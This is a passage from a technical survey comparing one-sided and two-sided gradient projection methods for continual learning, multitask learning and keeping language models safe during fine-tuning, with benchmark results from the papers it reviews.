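Hess and colleagues report that earlier benchmark studies consistently found higher final accuracy for replay than for GEM or A-GEM. They suspect the cause is the objective, since GEM minimizes only the new task's loss and uses its stored examples only to check updates. Later work found that overfitting from training on those examples was less damaging than Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had expected.

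Hess and colleagues' runs show why final accuracy is not enough to judge a method. They used three Rotated MNIST tasks, with digits rotated by 0, 80 and 160 degrees, and stored 100 examples of each digit per task. The lowest accuracy in the table is the network's worst score on each old task at any point after learning it, averaged over those tasks.

| Method, learning rate 0.1 | Final accuracy (%) | Lowest accuracy (%) |
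|---|---|---|
| plain training | 52.8 | 20.9 |
| A-GEM | 65.2 | 33.0 |
| GEM | 91.8 | 43.6 |
| replay | 91.9 | 83.1 |

GEM's final accuracy matched replay's, but during training its accuracy on old tasks fell temporarily to 43.6%, a drop called the stability gap. With a learning rate of 0.001, GEM's lowest accuracy was 84.6%, about the same as replay's 84.9%, and its final accuracy was higher (90.8% against 87.6%). First-order constraints are more accurate for smaller steps, which may explain much of this improvement.

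Constraining each old task separately explains only part of the large gap between GEM and A-GEM. GEM also used a margin of γ = 0.5, which puts a minimum weight on every old task's gradient whenever any of them conflicts with the update. On those steps, GEM partly trains on the stored examples, as replay does.

Hess and colleagues then applied the two projections to the replay gradient itself. The five tasks in Domain CIFAR share 20 broad categories, but the kinds of object in each category change from task to task. The two Split datasets have ten and twenty tasks. Each task adds new classes, and the network must choose among all classes seen so far.

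| Benchmark | Replay: final | With A-GEM: final | With GEM: final | Replay: lowest | With A-GEM: lowest | With GEM: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 91.9 | 91.8 | 93.7 | 83.1 | 82.5 | 84.1 |
| Domain CIFAR | 48.6 | 48.6 | 23.9 | 33.2 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 7.1 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 16.9 | 16.9 | 4.7 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

A-GEM changed almost nothing, and some algebra shows why. Let g be the new task's gradient and a the gradient on the replayed examples. While learning task t, their replay method follows g/t + (1 − 1/t)a. This combined gradient conflicts with a only if

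a·g < −(t − 1)‖a‖²

On the second task, the one-sided rule acts only if g opposes a strongly enough to outweigh one full copy of a, and on the fifth task g must outweigh four. Replay therefore removes most conflicts before the rule can act. On Domain CIFAR with a single pass through the data, A-GEM never changed a gradient.

A two-sided rule would make little sense here, because removing the component along a from the combined gradient would delete the replay term and leave only the projected new gradient, divided by t. A two-sided method that works with replay has to protect directions other than a.

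GEM helped on Rotated MNIST but caused a collapse on the natural images. Hess and colleagues traced the Domain CIFAR collapse to the margin γ, since it no longer occurred when γ was below 0.05. The margin therefore damaged training, rather than the one-sided inequality itself. GEM was also slow, taking 252 seconds on single-pass Split CIFAR-100, compared with 62 for replay with A-GEM and 59 for replay alone.

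Some two-sided methods can compete with replay while storing no examples. *FOGO* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) is an optimizer that keeps a compact set of past update directions. Within a task, it mainly removes the components of new updates that oppose these directions. After the task ends, it freezes some of the directions and suppresses later movement both ways along them. FOGO builds on Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strengths of the different directions within an update.

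One benchmark trains a pretrained image network on four visual styles in sequence: photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. FOGO without replay reached 87.9% average accuracy with 6.8 points of forgetting. Replay under Adam reached 87.5% with 9.8 points, and used 57.4 MB of memory compared with FOGO's 0.55 MB. Most of FOGO's accuracy came from its underlying optimizer, Muon, which reached 87.8% without any memory, but with 9.4 points of forgetting. Adding replay to Muon gave 89.2% and 7.6 points, and adding it to FOGO gave 90.2% and 4.2 points. On this benchmark, FOGO's stored directions mostly reduced forgetting, and adding replay improved both forgetting and accuracy.

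A version of FOGO with a larger memory also beat GPM on ten CIFAR-100 tasks without replay, scoring 72.1% against 70.7% over four runs with similar memory use. Both methods used strict two-sided projection in this test, so the difference comes from the choice of directions and optimizer, not from whether the projection was one-sided or two-sided.

### Continual learning in language models

Hu and colleagues also compared projection with replay in their language-model experiments on eight text domains, both in an ordinary setting and with strong overlap between the domains' gradients. The table shows forgetting by their measure; lower is better.

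| Method | Ordinary setting | Strong overlap |
|---|---|---|
| no protection | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| two-sided projection methods | 10.3 to 10.8 | 12.5 to 12.8 |
| 0.5% replay buffer | 9.8 | 11.6 |
| adaptive projection with Adam's divisor repaired | 9.1 | 9.4 |

Replay beat the standard projection methods in both settings. Under strong overlap, OGD, GPM, Adam-NSCL and a fourth projection method were barely better than no protection. They all protected only four directions per group of parameters, which may partly explain their weakness. The way they were combined with Adam also mattered, since the method in the last row also uses projection and did better than replay. Plasticity hardly differed in the ordinary setting. After 500 steps on a new domain, the perplexity-based score (lower is better) was 44.8 without protection, 45.0 with replay and 45.3 to 45.8 with standard projection.

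Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on eight instruction tasks in sequence. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text. The methods InfLoRA and O-LoRA freeze the small adapters trained on earlier tasks and give each new task its own adapter, nearly orthogonal to the old ones.

| Method | Average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW (a variant of Adam) | 47.1 | 5.2 |
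| Muon | 48.6 | 6.1 |
| InfLoRA | 47.3 | 1.8 |
| O-LoRA | 50.1 | 1.2 |
| FOGO | 50.4 | 3.9 |

FOGO had the highest average, but it led O-LoRA by only 0.3 points and forgot about three times as much as O-LoRA did. InfLoRA forgot little, but its average was no better than AdamW's, a common tradeoff when a method protects old tasks. On ten visual question-answering tasks with LLaVA-7B, a model that handles images and text, FOGO had total forgetting of 7.1, compared with 17.4 for Muon, and average accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 60.9%. Neither experiment included replay or a standard one-sided method.

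*GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA* (2026) tests one-sided methods on a language model. It trains small adapters on AG News, a dataset of news articles, and changes how common each topic is from one stage to the next. An iterative approximation of GEM matched exact GEM's accuracy in far less projection time and was more accurate than A-GEM. This result favors constraining old tasks separately over averaging them, but the paper leaves repeated runs with different random seeds to future work.

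Another option is to make gradient conflicts rarer. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) combines replay with updates that encourage gradients from different batches to align. This improved both retention and new learning with negligible extra computation.

### Experiments that change only the constraint

Whether the model receives task labels can matter more than whether the projection is one-sided or two-sided. Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, note that projection methods mainly target settings where the model is given the task label for each input at test time. With the label, the model only has to choose among that task's classes. Without it, the model must also distinguish old classes from new ones, and unlike replay, projection alone never trains it on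 examples of both together.

Differences in test setup help explain why projection looks strong in some studies and weak in others. Farajtabar and colleagues gave each Split MNIST task its own output layer, and GPM's protocol provides the task label, while Hess and colleagues used one shared output layer. Momeni and Liu say other approaches do better with or without task labels. Reserving separate parameters for each task can prevent forgetting entirely when task labels are available. If they aren't, a frozen pretrained model with stored statistics for each class can match the accuracy of training on all classes together.

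A clean test of one-sided against two-sided projection would change only the constraint, from a·u ≥ 0 to a·u = 0, and keep the network, optimizer, stored examples and reference gradients the same. None of the comparisons above does this. The closest evidence comes from experiments that add one of the two designs to an otherwise unchanged system. Hess and colleagues added A-GEM, which uses the one-sided rule, to replay, and final accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 went from 22.8% to 22.4%.

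Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test of the two-sided rule, also on ten CIFAR-100 tasks with replay. Muon alone reached 16.6% accuracy with 70.2 points of forgetting. Adding strict projection away from stored directions gave 16.3% and left forgetting at 70.2 points. Neither rule made a measurable difference once the network was replaying old examples. FOGO, which has a more selective memory, did better at 20.9% and 66.1 points, but replay with plain Adam matched it at 21.0% and 66.2 points.

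Their breakdown of FOGO comes closest to testing both designs in one system. On five CIFAR-10 tasks with replay, they started from a version without directional memory and added its parts one at a time:

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| no directional memory | 40.8 | 57.0 |
| with one-sided removal of conflicts | 42.9 | 55.1 |
| with two-sided protection of old tasks as well | 44.9 | 52.9 |

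Each addition raised accuracy by about two points and reduced forgetting by about the same amount. The one-sided part uses directions from recent updates and removes only a fraction of each conflict, while the two-sided part uses frozen directions from earlier tasks. The similar gains suggest that the designs can complement each other, but they don't show which would do better if both used the same directions. The results also varied by about three points between runs.

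## Which design works better when several objectives are trained at once?

When all objectives matter equally, one-sided methods such as PCGrad usually do no better than a weighted sum of the losses. When one objective matters more than the others, a two-sided method beat PCGrad in several experiments, but it also used a less noisy reference gradient, which probably explains most of the gain.

### PCGrad's original results

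Yu and colleagues expected clipping to help most when three conditions coincide: the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the summed loss has high curvature. The longer gradient then dominates the sum. Because of the curvature, a step helps the dominant task less than the gradients predict and harms the other task more. They prove that a PCGrad step on two tasks ends at a summed loss no higher than an ordinary step's if the curvature and learning rate are large enough and

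cos φ ≤ −2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

where φ is the angle between the gradients. If one gradient is five times as long as the other, the cosine must be about −0.38 or lower. If the lengths are equal, the gradients must point in exactly opposite directions.

"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" adds PCGrad to existing multitask networks for images. On the indoor scenes of NYUv2 and the street scenes of Cityscapes, the network labels each pixel and estimates depth. On CIFAR-100, each of 20 broad categories is a separate task.

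| Benchmark and measure | Without PCGrad | With PCGrad |
|---|---|---|
| NYUv2, pixel labeling (mean overlap, %) | 17.67 | 20.17 |
| NYUv2, depth (absolute error) | 0.5927 | 0.5904 |
| Cityscapes, pixel labeling (mean overlap, %) | 53.04 | 53.59 |
| Cityscapes, depth (absolute error) | 0.0144 | 0.0171 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks (accuracy, %) | 74.7 | 77.5 |

PCGrad improved four of these five measures but worsened depth estimates on Cityscapes. On CelebA, where the network predicts 40 facial attributes, PCGrad's average error was 8.69%, compared with 8.95% for MGDA.

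The largest gains came in reinforcement learning on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. With PCGrad, one network learned all ten tasks in the smaller benchmark and about 70% of the 50 tasks in the larger one. Without PCGrad, a shared network learned fewer than half of the tasks in each benchmark. Training a separate network for each task eventually matched PCGrad, but required about 2 million more samples on the smaller benchmark and 15 million more on the larger.

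PCGrad seemed to help for different reasons in supervised and reinforcement learning. On NYUv2, the training losses fell at a similar rate with and without PCGrad, but the validation loss ended lower with it on two of three tasks. Yu and colleagues concluded that PCGrad acts as a regularizer in supervised learning, reducing overfitting. In reinforcement learning, it improved training itself.

### When a weighted sum does as well

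If PCGrad mainly reduces overfitting, regularization that takes less compute might do the same. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues tested this in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) by comparing PCGrad, MGDA and other methods with a plain sum of the losses. They gave every method standard regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, and used validation data to choose models before measuring test performance. No method consistently beat the plain sum on two-digit images, CelebA, Cityscapes or either Meta-World benchmark.

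Their Meta-World result contradicts the one in the original PCGrad paper. They attribute the plain sum's earlier weakness to rewards that had not been normalized, or put on a common scale across tasks. When they normalized the rewards, penalized large weights and stored more past experience, the plain sum matched PCGrad on ten tasks. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

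The plain sum was also much faster. PCGrad took about 35 times as long per pass through CelebA, because it computed 40 separate gradients. On the 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion by tuning the weights of the losses. In large experiments on language and vision tasks, specialized multitask methods did no better than ordinary training could.

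The algebra of PCGrad helps explain these results. For two conflicting gradients, its update is itself a weighted sum:

u = (1 − cos φ / R) g₁ + (1 − R cos φ) g₂, where R = ‖g₁‖/‖g₂‖

For g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 4), PCGrad adds the gradients with weights of 4 and 1.12, so it mostly strengthens the shorter one. A developer could do something similar by giving that task's loss a larger weight, although PCGrad recalculates its weights at every step. If the gradients have equal lengths, both weights are 1 − cos φ, so PCGrad lengthens the step without changing its direction. At a cosine of −0.05, the step is 5% longer.

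*Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) reports that once the gradients from a video generator's two training tasks were nearly orthogonal, clipping followed almost the same path as ordinary mixed training and improved the results only marginally. *PiKE* also found nearly orthogonal gradients in large-scale language-model training, so clipping would typically make similarly small changes there.

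With more than two tasks, the random order of clipping also makes PCGrad's weights random. In Yu and colleagues' tests on 50 robot tasks, a random order did significantly better than a fixed one. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the randomness itself reduces overfitting. They also tested GradDrop, which randomly drops gradient entries whose signs conflict between tasks. On CelebA, a version that ignored the signs gave nearly the same results, which suggests that GradDrop's benefit there did not come from detecting conflicts.

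### What a weighted sum can miss

Kurin and colleagues leave open the possibility that a plain sum does worse in some settings. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* notes that equal weights can leave some tasks performing poorly. *AutoScale* (2025) agrees that weighted sums often match or beat more complex methods, but notes that good weights are hard to find without many training runs and proposes a way to find them in a single run.

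A weighted sum also cannot reach every useful compromise. Suppose training could produce three models, with loss pairs of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). With weights w and 1 − w, the first two models have weighted losses of 1 − w and w, so the lower of the two is at most 0.5. The balanced model's weighted loss is always 0.6, so minimizing the weighted sum never selects it. PCGrad can stop at such a compromise, but the developer does not control which one.

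*Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) found some large gains over a fixed weighted sum when a single task has several losses. A version of MGDA that first normalizes the gradients lowered the measured distance between an image model's face reconstructions and real images from 79.0 to 46.6. In drug design, multi-objective reinforcement learning raised the share of molecules that met all three property criteria from 23.5% to 54.1%. These are selected results, and neither shows that one-sided clipping works better, since normalized MGDA searches for a direction that lowers every loss.

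### Removing the main direction from an auxiliary gradient

Developers often care more about one objective than another. For example, they may train on a large general dataset while also wanting good results on a small specialized one. A projection method can then leave the main objective's gradient unchanged and edit only the auxiliary gradient.

Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Careful with that Scalpel*, do this with a two-sided method called Bloop (bilevel optimization with orthogonal projection). If m is the main gradient and h is the auxiliary gradient, the edited gradient is

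u = m + λ(h − (h·m / ‖m‖²) m)

where λ sets the weight of the auxiliary objective. The part in parentheses is at right angles to m. To first order, the main loss therefore falls by η‖m‖², exactly as it would without the auxiliary objective.

The table compares this with other rules for m = (1, 0) and λ = 1. Dynamic Barrier, an earlier method by Gong and Liu, is one-sided but has a stricter threshold. In the version that Hsieh and colleagues tested, the main loss must fall at least as fast as in ordinary training.

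| Rule | Agreeing h = (3, 4): main loss | Agreeing: auxiliary loss | Conflicting h = (−3, 4): main loss | Conflicting: auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| main gradient only | −η | −3η | −η | +3η |
| weighted sum | −4η | −28η | +2η | −22η |
| PCGrad | −4η | −28η | −0.64η | −16η |
| clip h only on conflict | −4η | −28η | −η | −13η |
| Dynamic Barrier | −3η | −25η | −η | −13η |
| Bloop | −η | −19η | −η | −13η |

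Bloop aims for the lowest auxiliary loss among the networks that minimize the main loss. Suppose the main loss is ½x² and the auxiliary loss is ½((x − 1)² + y²), so the ideal point is x = y = 0. A weighted sum with λ = 0.1 ends at about x = 0.09. A smaller λ brings x closer to zero but makes y shrink more slowly. Bloop follows the gradient (x, λy), which leads to the ideal point for any positive λ. If x starts between 0 and 1, the main and auxiliary gradients conflict, so removing the auxiliary gradient's component along the main gradient only when they conflict gives the same path. Bloop's advantage over the weighted sum therefore doesn't depend on removing components that agree.

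With small batches, projection can remove very little, because a noisy estimate of m is nearly at right angles to almost any other vector. Hsieh and colleagues calculate that when noise dominates, projection removes on average only 1/p of the auxiliary gradient, where p is the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, that is one millionth, so the update is almost the same as a weighted sum of the gradients.

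They therefore project against a moving average of the main gradient:

m̄ ← (1 − ρ)m̄ + ρm

The usual setting is ρ = 0.01, so the average mostly reflects the last hundred or so batches. In a language-model test, ρ = 0.9 gave almost the same training path as a weighted sum, because the average was still noisy. With ρ = 0.001, the average was out of date and both losses were worse.

The experiments varied λ and compared the trade-offs between the two losses. Each row below compares Bloop with a weighted sum, PCGrad and Dynamic Barrier.

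| Main objective | Auxiliary objective | Bloop's trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| classify MNIST digits | limit the network's sensitivity to input changes | better in training, less clearly in testing |
| classify ImageNet photos | keep the weights small | better |
| classify CIFAR-10 images | classify digits laid over them | slightly better |
| predict text in 30 million web examples | predict text in 20,000 news examples | much better |
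| translate 36 million sentence pairs | translate 10,000 higher-quality pairs | much better |
| classify ImageNet photos | classify CIFAR-10 images | no difference |

Hsieh and colleagues suspect that the two objectives in the last experiment did not conflict enough for gradient surgery to help. The network could improve on CIFAR-10 without getting worse on ImageNet.

PCGrad and Dynamic Barrier performed much like the weighted sum in all the experiments. Dynamic Barrier gives the same update as Bloop without the moving average, unless the auxiliary gradient agrees very strongly with the main one. The moving average therefore seems to matter more than always removing the auxiliary gradient's component along the main gradient. A one-sided rule with the same moving average might have done as well as Bloop, but the experiments did not include one.

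### Staying close to the pretrained weights

Fine-tuning can improve a model on familiar data while making it less reliable on other data. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, treat closeness to the pretrained weights as a second objective. Their method, DiGraP, uses half the squared distance between the current weights θ and the pretrained weights θ₀, ½‖θ − θ₀‖². Computing its gradient, a = θ − θ₀, requires no extra data or second backward pass.

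DiGraP applies the one-sided rule to each layer separately, but removes only a fraction ω of the conflicting component. Full projection (ω = 1) would, to first order, stop a layer from moving farther from its pretrained weights. That would be especially harmful early in training, when the model has barely begun to adapt, so DiGraP starts with ω = 0 and learns a value for each layer during training. A two-sided rule would also needlessly stop a layer from moving back toward its pretrained weights.

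Huang and colleagues compared DiGraP with ordinary fine-tuning and with FTP, which directly limits how far each layer can move. In the first two experiments in the table, they trained on photos and tested on other styles, such as sketches and paintings. In the third, they trained PaliGemma, a model for images and text, to answer questions about images, then tested it on related datasets (near) and on datasets with different image and text sources (far). The scores are accuracy in percent.

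| Experiment | Test data | Ordinary fine-tuning | FTP | DiGraP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image classifier | familiar | 81.99 | 82.17 | 82.20 |
| image classifier | shifted | 34.47 | 37.62 | 38.01 |
| PaliGemma, naming images | familiar | 92.57 | 87.49 | 92.72 |
| PaliGemma, naming images | shifted | 59.60 | 58.59 | 61.17 |
| PaliGemma, answering questions | familiar | 86.29 | 81.77 | 87.40 |
| PaliGemma, answering questions | near | 75.08 | 72.29 | 75.87 |
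| PaliGemma, answering questions | far | 37.77 | 41.95 | 38.77 |

DiGraP improved on ordinary fine-tuning in every row. FTP did better than DiGraP on the far datasets, but its accuracy on familiar questions was more than five points lower. Huang and colleagues think FTP's constraint is stronger, which would explain both results.

The benefit of learning ω is less certain. On the image-naming task, fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 gave shifted accuracies of 60.39%, 60.11% and 60.82%, against 61.17% for the learned version. But when Huang and colleagues varied how quickly ω could adapt, the learned version's accuracy ranged from 59.96%, which is below all three fixed values, to 61.17%.

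### Should an auxiliary gradient keep the part that agrees?

If two objectives are identical, adding their gradients doubles the step. Bloop removes the duplicate gradient and takes the same step as training on the main objective alone. Whether the single or doubled step is better depends on the learning rate. Suppose both losses are ½x² and training starts at x = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the single step reaches 0.9 and the doubled step reaches 0.8, so keeping the duplicate speeds up training. With a learning rate of 1.2, the single step reaches −0.2, but the doubled step overshoots to −1.4 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.98.

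A comparison of methods should tune the learning rate separately for each one. Hsieh and colleagues mostly kept settings that suited the main loss alone. This may have favored Bloop, because Bloop leaves first-order progress on that loss unchanged.

Yu and colleagues offer some evidence for keeping the components on which task gradients agree. On the ten robot tasks, PCGrad had a much higher success rate than CosReg, which pushes the cosine between task gradients toward zero. They conclude that training should preserve positive cosines. However, CosReg adds a penalty to the loss instead of projecting gradients, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing agreeing components.

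Dery, Dauphin and Grangier (2021), in *Auxiliary Task Update Decomposition*, tested this question more directly. They computed a gradient for each example in a batch of the main task and used an approximate singular value decomposition to find the main directions among these gradients, usually 5 to 20. Along each direction, they compared the signs of the auxiliary gradient and the average main-task gradient. The arbitrary sign of a singular vector doesn't affect this comparison, because reversing the vector reverses both signs.

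Dery and colleagues split the auxiliary gradient into a helpful part, a harmful part and a neutral part outside the chosen directions, then give each part its own weight. Suppose the main gradient is (1, 1, 0), the auxiliary gradient is (3, −2, 4), and the first two coordinates are the chosen directions. The inner product is +1, so an ordinary one-sided rule would keep the whole auxiliary gradient, even though only the 3 is helpful, while the −2 is harmful and the 4 is neutral.

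| Treatment of the auxiliary gradient | Result | Change in main loss |
|---|---|---|
| keep everything | (3, −2, 4) | −η |
| drop the harmful part | (3, 0, 4) | −3η |
| reverse the harmful part | (3, 2, 4) | −5η |
| drop both the helpful and harmful parts | (0, 0, 4) | 0 |
| drop the helpful part, reverse the harmful part | (0, 2, 4) | −2η |

Dropping only the harmful part is the one-sided design, applied to each direction separately. Dropping both parts is the two-sided design.

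In one experiment, each of the 20 broad CIFAR-100 categories in turn was the main task, with 2,000 training images, and the other classes were the auxiliary task. In another, the main task was to distinguish cats from dogs, with only 50 training images of each.

| Method | CIFAR-100 categories (accuracy, %) | Cats and dogs (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| main task only | 57.6 | 53.6 |
| auxiliary training first | 70.2 | 64.5 |
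| ordinary multitask training | 75.5 | 65.3 |
| PCGrad | 75.6 | 64.2 |
| Dery and colleagues' best settings | 76.1 | 67.1 |

On all 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, the best method kept the helpful part. Reversing the harmful part worked best on 11 tasks, ordinary multitask training on six and PCGrad on three. On cats and dogs, the best setting dropped both parts. Dery and colleagues suggest that this reduced overfitting, because the helpful part pushes the network to fit its few images more closely. In one experiment on a chest X-ray task with 5,000 training images, the best setting also dropped the helpful part, but reversed the harmful part.

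The amount of data may therefore determine which design works better, but the evidence is weak. The 1.8-point lead over multitask training on cats and dogs is not much larger than the variation between runs, which is about 1.3 points for each method. In a smaller search on the same task, Dery and colleagues tried only settings that kept the helpful part and reached 62.2%. This is well below 67.1%, but the result varied by 4 points between runs, and the smaller search may explain some of the gap.

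## Can projection keep a language model safe while it is fine-tuned?

Projection can limit the safety damage from fine-tuning, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the projection itself. The one-sided method with the best results, SafeGrad, also adds a gradient that trains the model to stay safe, and its experiments did not test that gradient without the projection. In a separate comparison that included two-sided projection, a simple penalty for departing from the original model's predictions worked best.

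Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can undo this training even when the new data is harmless. Most of the methods below compute their reference gradients from data. Some use safety examples to protect the model's refusals, and others use general examples to protect its abilities during safety training.

### Clipping the user's gradient against a safety gradient

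Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may contain harmful examples. For this setting, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, propose a one-sided rule. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Compute the task gradient g on a batch of the user's data.
2. Compute the reference gradient a on a batch of trusted safety prompts.
3. If a·g < 0, remove the component of g along a.
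4. Add ρa to the result, where ρ is a weight that the developer sets, and update the parameters.

The safety loss is a KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted word probabilities have moved from the original model's. Training the model to reproduce a written refusal is more common.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, on 1,000 examples that mixed movie-review classification with answers to harmful requests. They used 100 safety examples and set ρ to 1. Llama Guard, a model trained to judge safety, checked Gemma's answers to harmful requests, and the table shows the percentage it flagged as unsafe. SafeInstr mixes the safety examples into the user's data. PTST leaves the safety instruction out of the prompt during fine-tuning and restores it when people use the model.

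| Method | 5% harmful data | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Average task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 93.4 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

SafeGrad's score hardly changed as the share of harmful data rose, while every other method got much worse. It also performed well on two other models, with average scores of 2.9 on Llama-3-8B and 5.8 on Qwen2.5-7B.

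The gradients conflicted more as the share of harmful data rose. Their cosine was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 with 25% and −0.16 when all the data was harmful. Clipping would therefore remove about 0.25% of first-order task progress at a cosine of −0.05 and 2.6% at −0.16, which fits the small loss of task accuracy.

The harmful scores may be less reliable than they look. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice or yes/no questions sometimes answered safety prompts with a single character. Llama Guard flagged many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Yi and colleagues also used Llama Guard after training on a classification task, but the sample answers they print are full sentences, so this problem probably doesn't explain the large gaps between methods.

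### How much does the added gradient do?

On a conflicting step, SafeGrad changes the safety loss by about −ηρ‖a‖². Without clipping, the change would be

−η(ρ‖a‖² + a·g)

which is still a fall if ρ‖a‖ is larger than ‖g‖ times the size of the cosine. At a cosine of −0.05 and ρ = 1, the safety gradient needs to be only a twentieth as long as the task gradient. Adding the two gradients would then lower the safety loss without any surgery.

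But the KL gradient starts at zero and grows only as the model moves away from the original. To see how clipping and adding work together, suppose the safety loss is 5x², so its gradient is 10x, and training starts at x = 0. The task gradient along x is always −3 and the learning rate is 0.01. After 100 steps, the results are:

| Update | x | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| task gradient only | 3 | 45 |
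| safety gradient added, no clipping | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| clipping, nothing added | 0.03 | 0.0045 |
| clipping and safety gradient added | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The added gradient alone lets x grow until the two gradients balance. Clipping alone stops the drift after one step but cannot reverse it. Using both brings x back to zero. A weight of 10 on the added gradient would match clipping alone, so a well-tuned penalty can do much of what clipping does. The example also overstates the benefit of clipping, because its two gradients point in exactly opposite directions along x, while those in the real experiment were almost at right angles.

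Yi and colleagues' other tests suggest that the choice of safety loss matters a lot. With 10% harmful data and only ten safety examples, SafeGrad scored 4.6 with the KL loss but 31.5 when trained on written refusals. Both versions clipped conflicting gradients, so clipping alone was not enough.

With 20% harmful data, the scores were 32.7 for SafeInstr, 11.7 for SafeGrad with written refusals, and 4.4 for SafeGrad with the KL loss. The drop from 32.7 to 11.7 may not come from clipping alone, because SafeGrad also gives the safety examples much more weight. SafeInstr mixes 100 safety examples with 1,000 user examples, so they make up about a tenth of the data. SafeGrad draws a separate safety batch at every step and gives that batch's average gradient the same weight as the user batch's.

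Raising ρ from 0.5 to 100 lowered the harmful score only from 4.4 to 3.4 and reduced task accuracy by about one point. Clipping may account for most of the safety benefit, or a penalty weight of 0.5 may already be enough. Yi and colleagues report no test of clipping alone, with ρ set to zero, or of the penalty alone, with the KL gradient kept but not clipped. Their method used almost four times as much GPU memory and time as plain fine-tuning, or about twice as much with written refusals.

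Other work supports the idea that a few safety examples can be enough. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report that safety gradients lie mostly in a few directions and that a single example can identify the main direction. Their method removes the parts of the task gradient that conflict with these directions, and they report that it recovers nearly all of the original model's safety. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) also finds that the gradient from one refusal closely matches that from a whole batch. These findings make SafeGrad's poor result with ten written refusals harder to explain. Perhaps the model soon memorizes the refusals, after which their loss gradient shrinks and no longer represents safety in general.

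Which gradient a method clips also matters. When the task and safety gradients conflict, *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) clips one of them at random, then adds the two. The random choice is meant to avoid favoring either objective, but it weakens the protection. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the task gradient is (−3, 4). Clipping the task gradient gives a total of (1, 4), which lowers the safety loss by η. Clipping the safety gradient gives (−2.36, 4.48), which raises the safety loss by 2.36η. Averaged over the two choices, the safety loss rises by 0.68η.

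### Protecting abilities during safety training

Safety training can make a model less capable, a loss known as the alignment tax. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore reverse the roles, so that g is the safety gradient and projection protects general abilities. Their method, OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment), is two-sided. It computes one reference gradient on examples of helpful answers and another on truthful ones, makes the two perpendicular with the Gram-Schmidt procedure, and removes the components along both from every safety gradient.

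They tested OGPSA with two kinds of training, using 10,000 safety examples. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to make the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely. The table shows each model's average score on four safety benchmarks and its average on six benchmarks of general abilities; higher is better. Before safety training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.8 for safety and 56.9 for abilities, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.7 and 49.3.

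| Model and training | Safety, ordinary | Safety, OGPSA | Abilities, ordinary | Abilities, OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, supervised | 85.4 | 83.1 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen, DPO | 72.6 | 78.9 | 55.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen, supervised then DPO | 88.4 | 87.8 | 51.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama, supervised | 79.8 | 80.1 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| Llama, DPO | 72.9 | 73.8 | 40.4 | 49.2 |
| Llama, supervised then DPO | 79.7 | 80.0 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

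OGPSA preserved abilities better in all six cases and usually kept about the same level of safety. The largest gain was for Llama under DPO, where OGPSA removed almost all of the alignment tax.

Sun and colleagues also give a summary score that averages the percentage change on each benchmark. For Qwen with both stages of training, OGPSA raised this score from 33.98 to 42.74. About 7.5 of those 8.8 points come from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where accuracy rose from 0.53% to 3.03%. The original model scored only 3.33%, so a small absolute change counts as a large percentage. The plain averages in the table show a smaller benefit.

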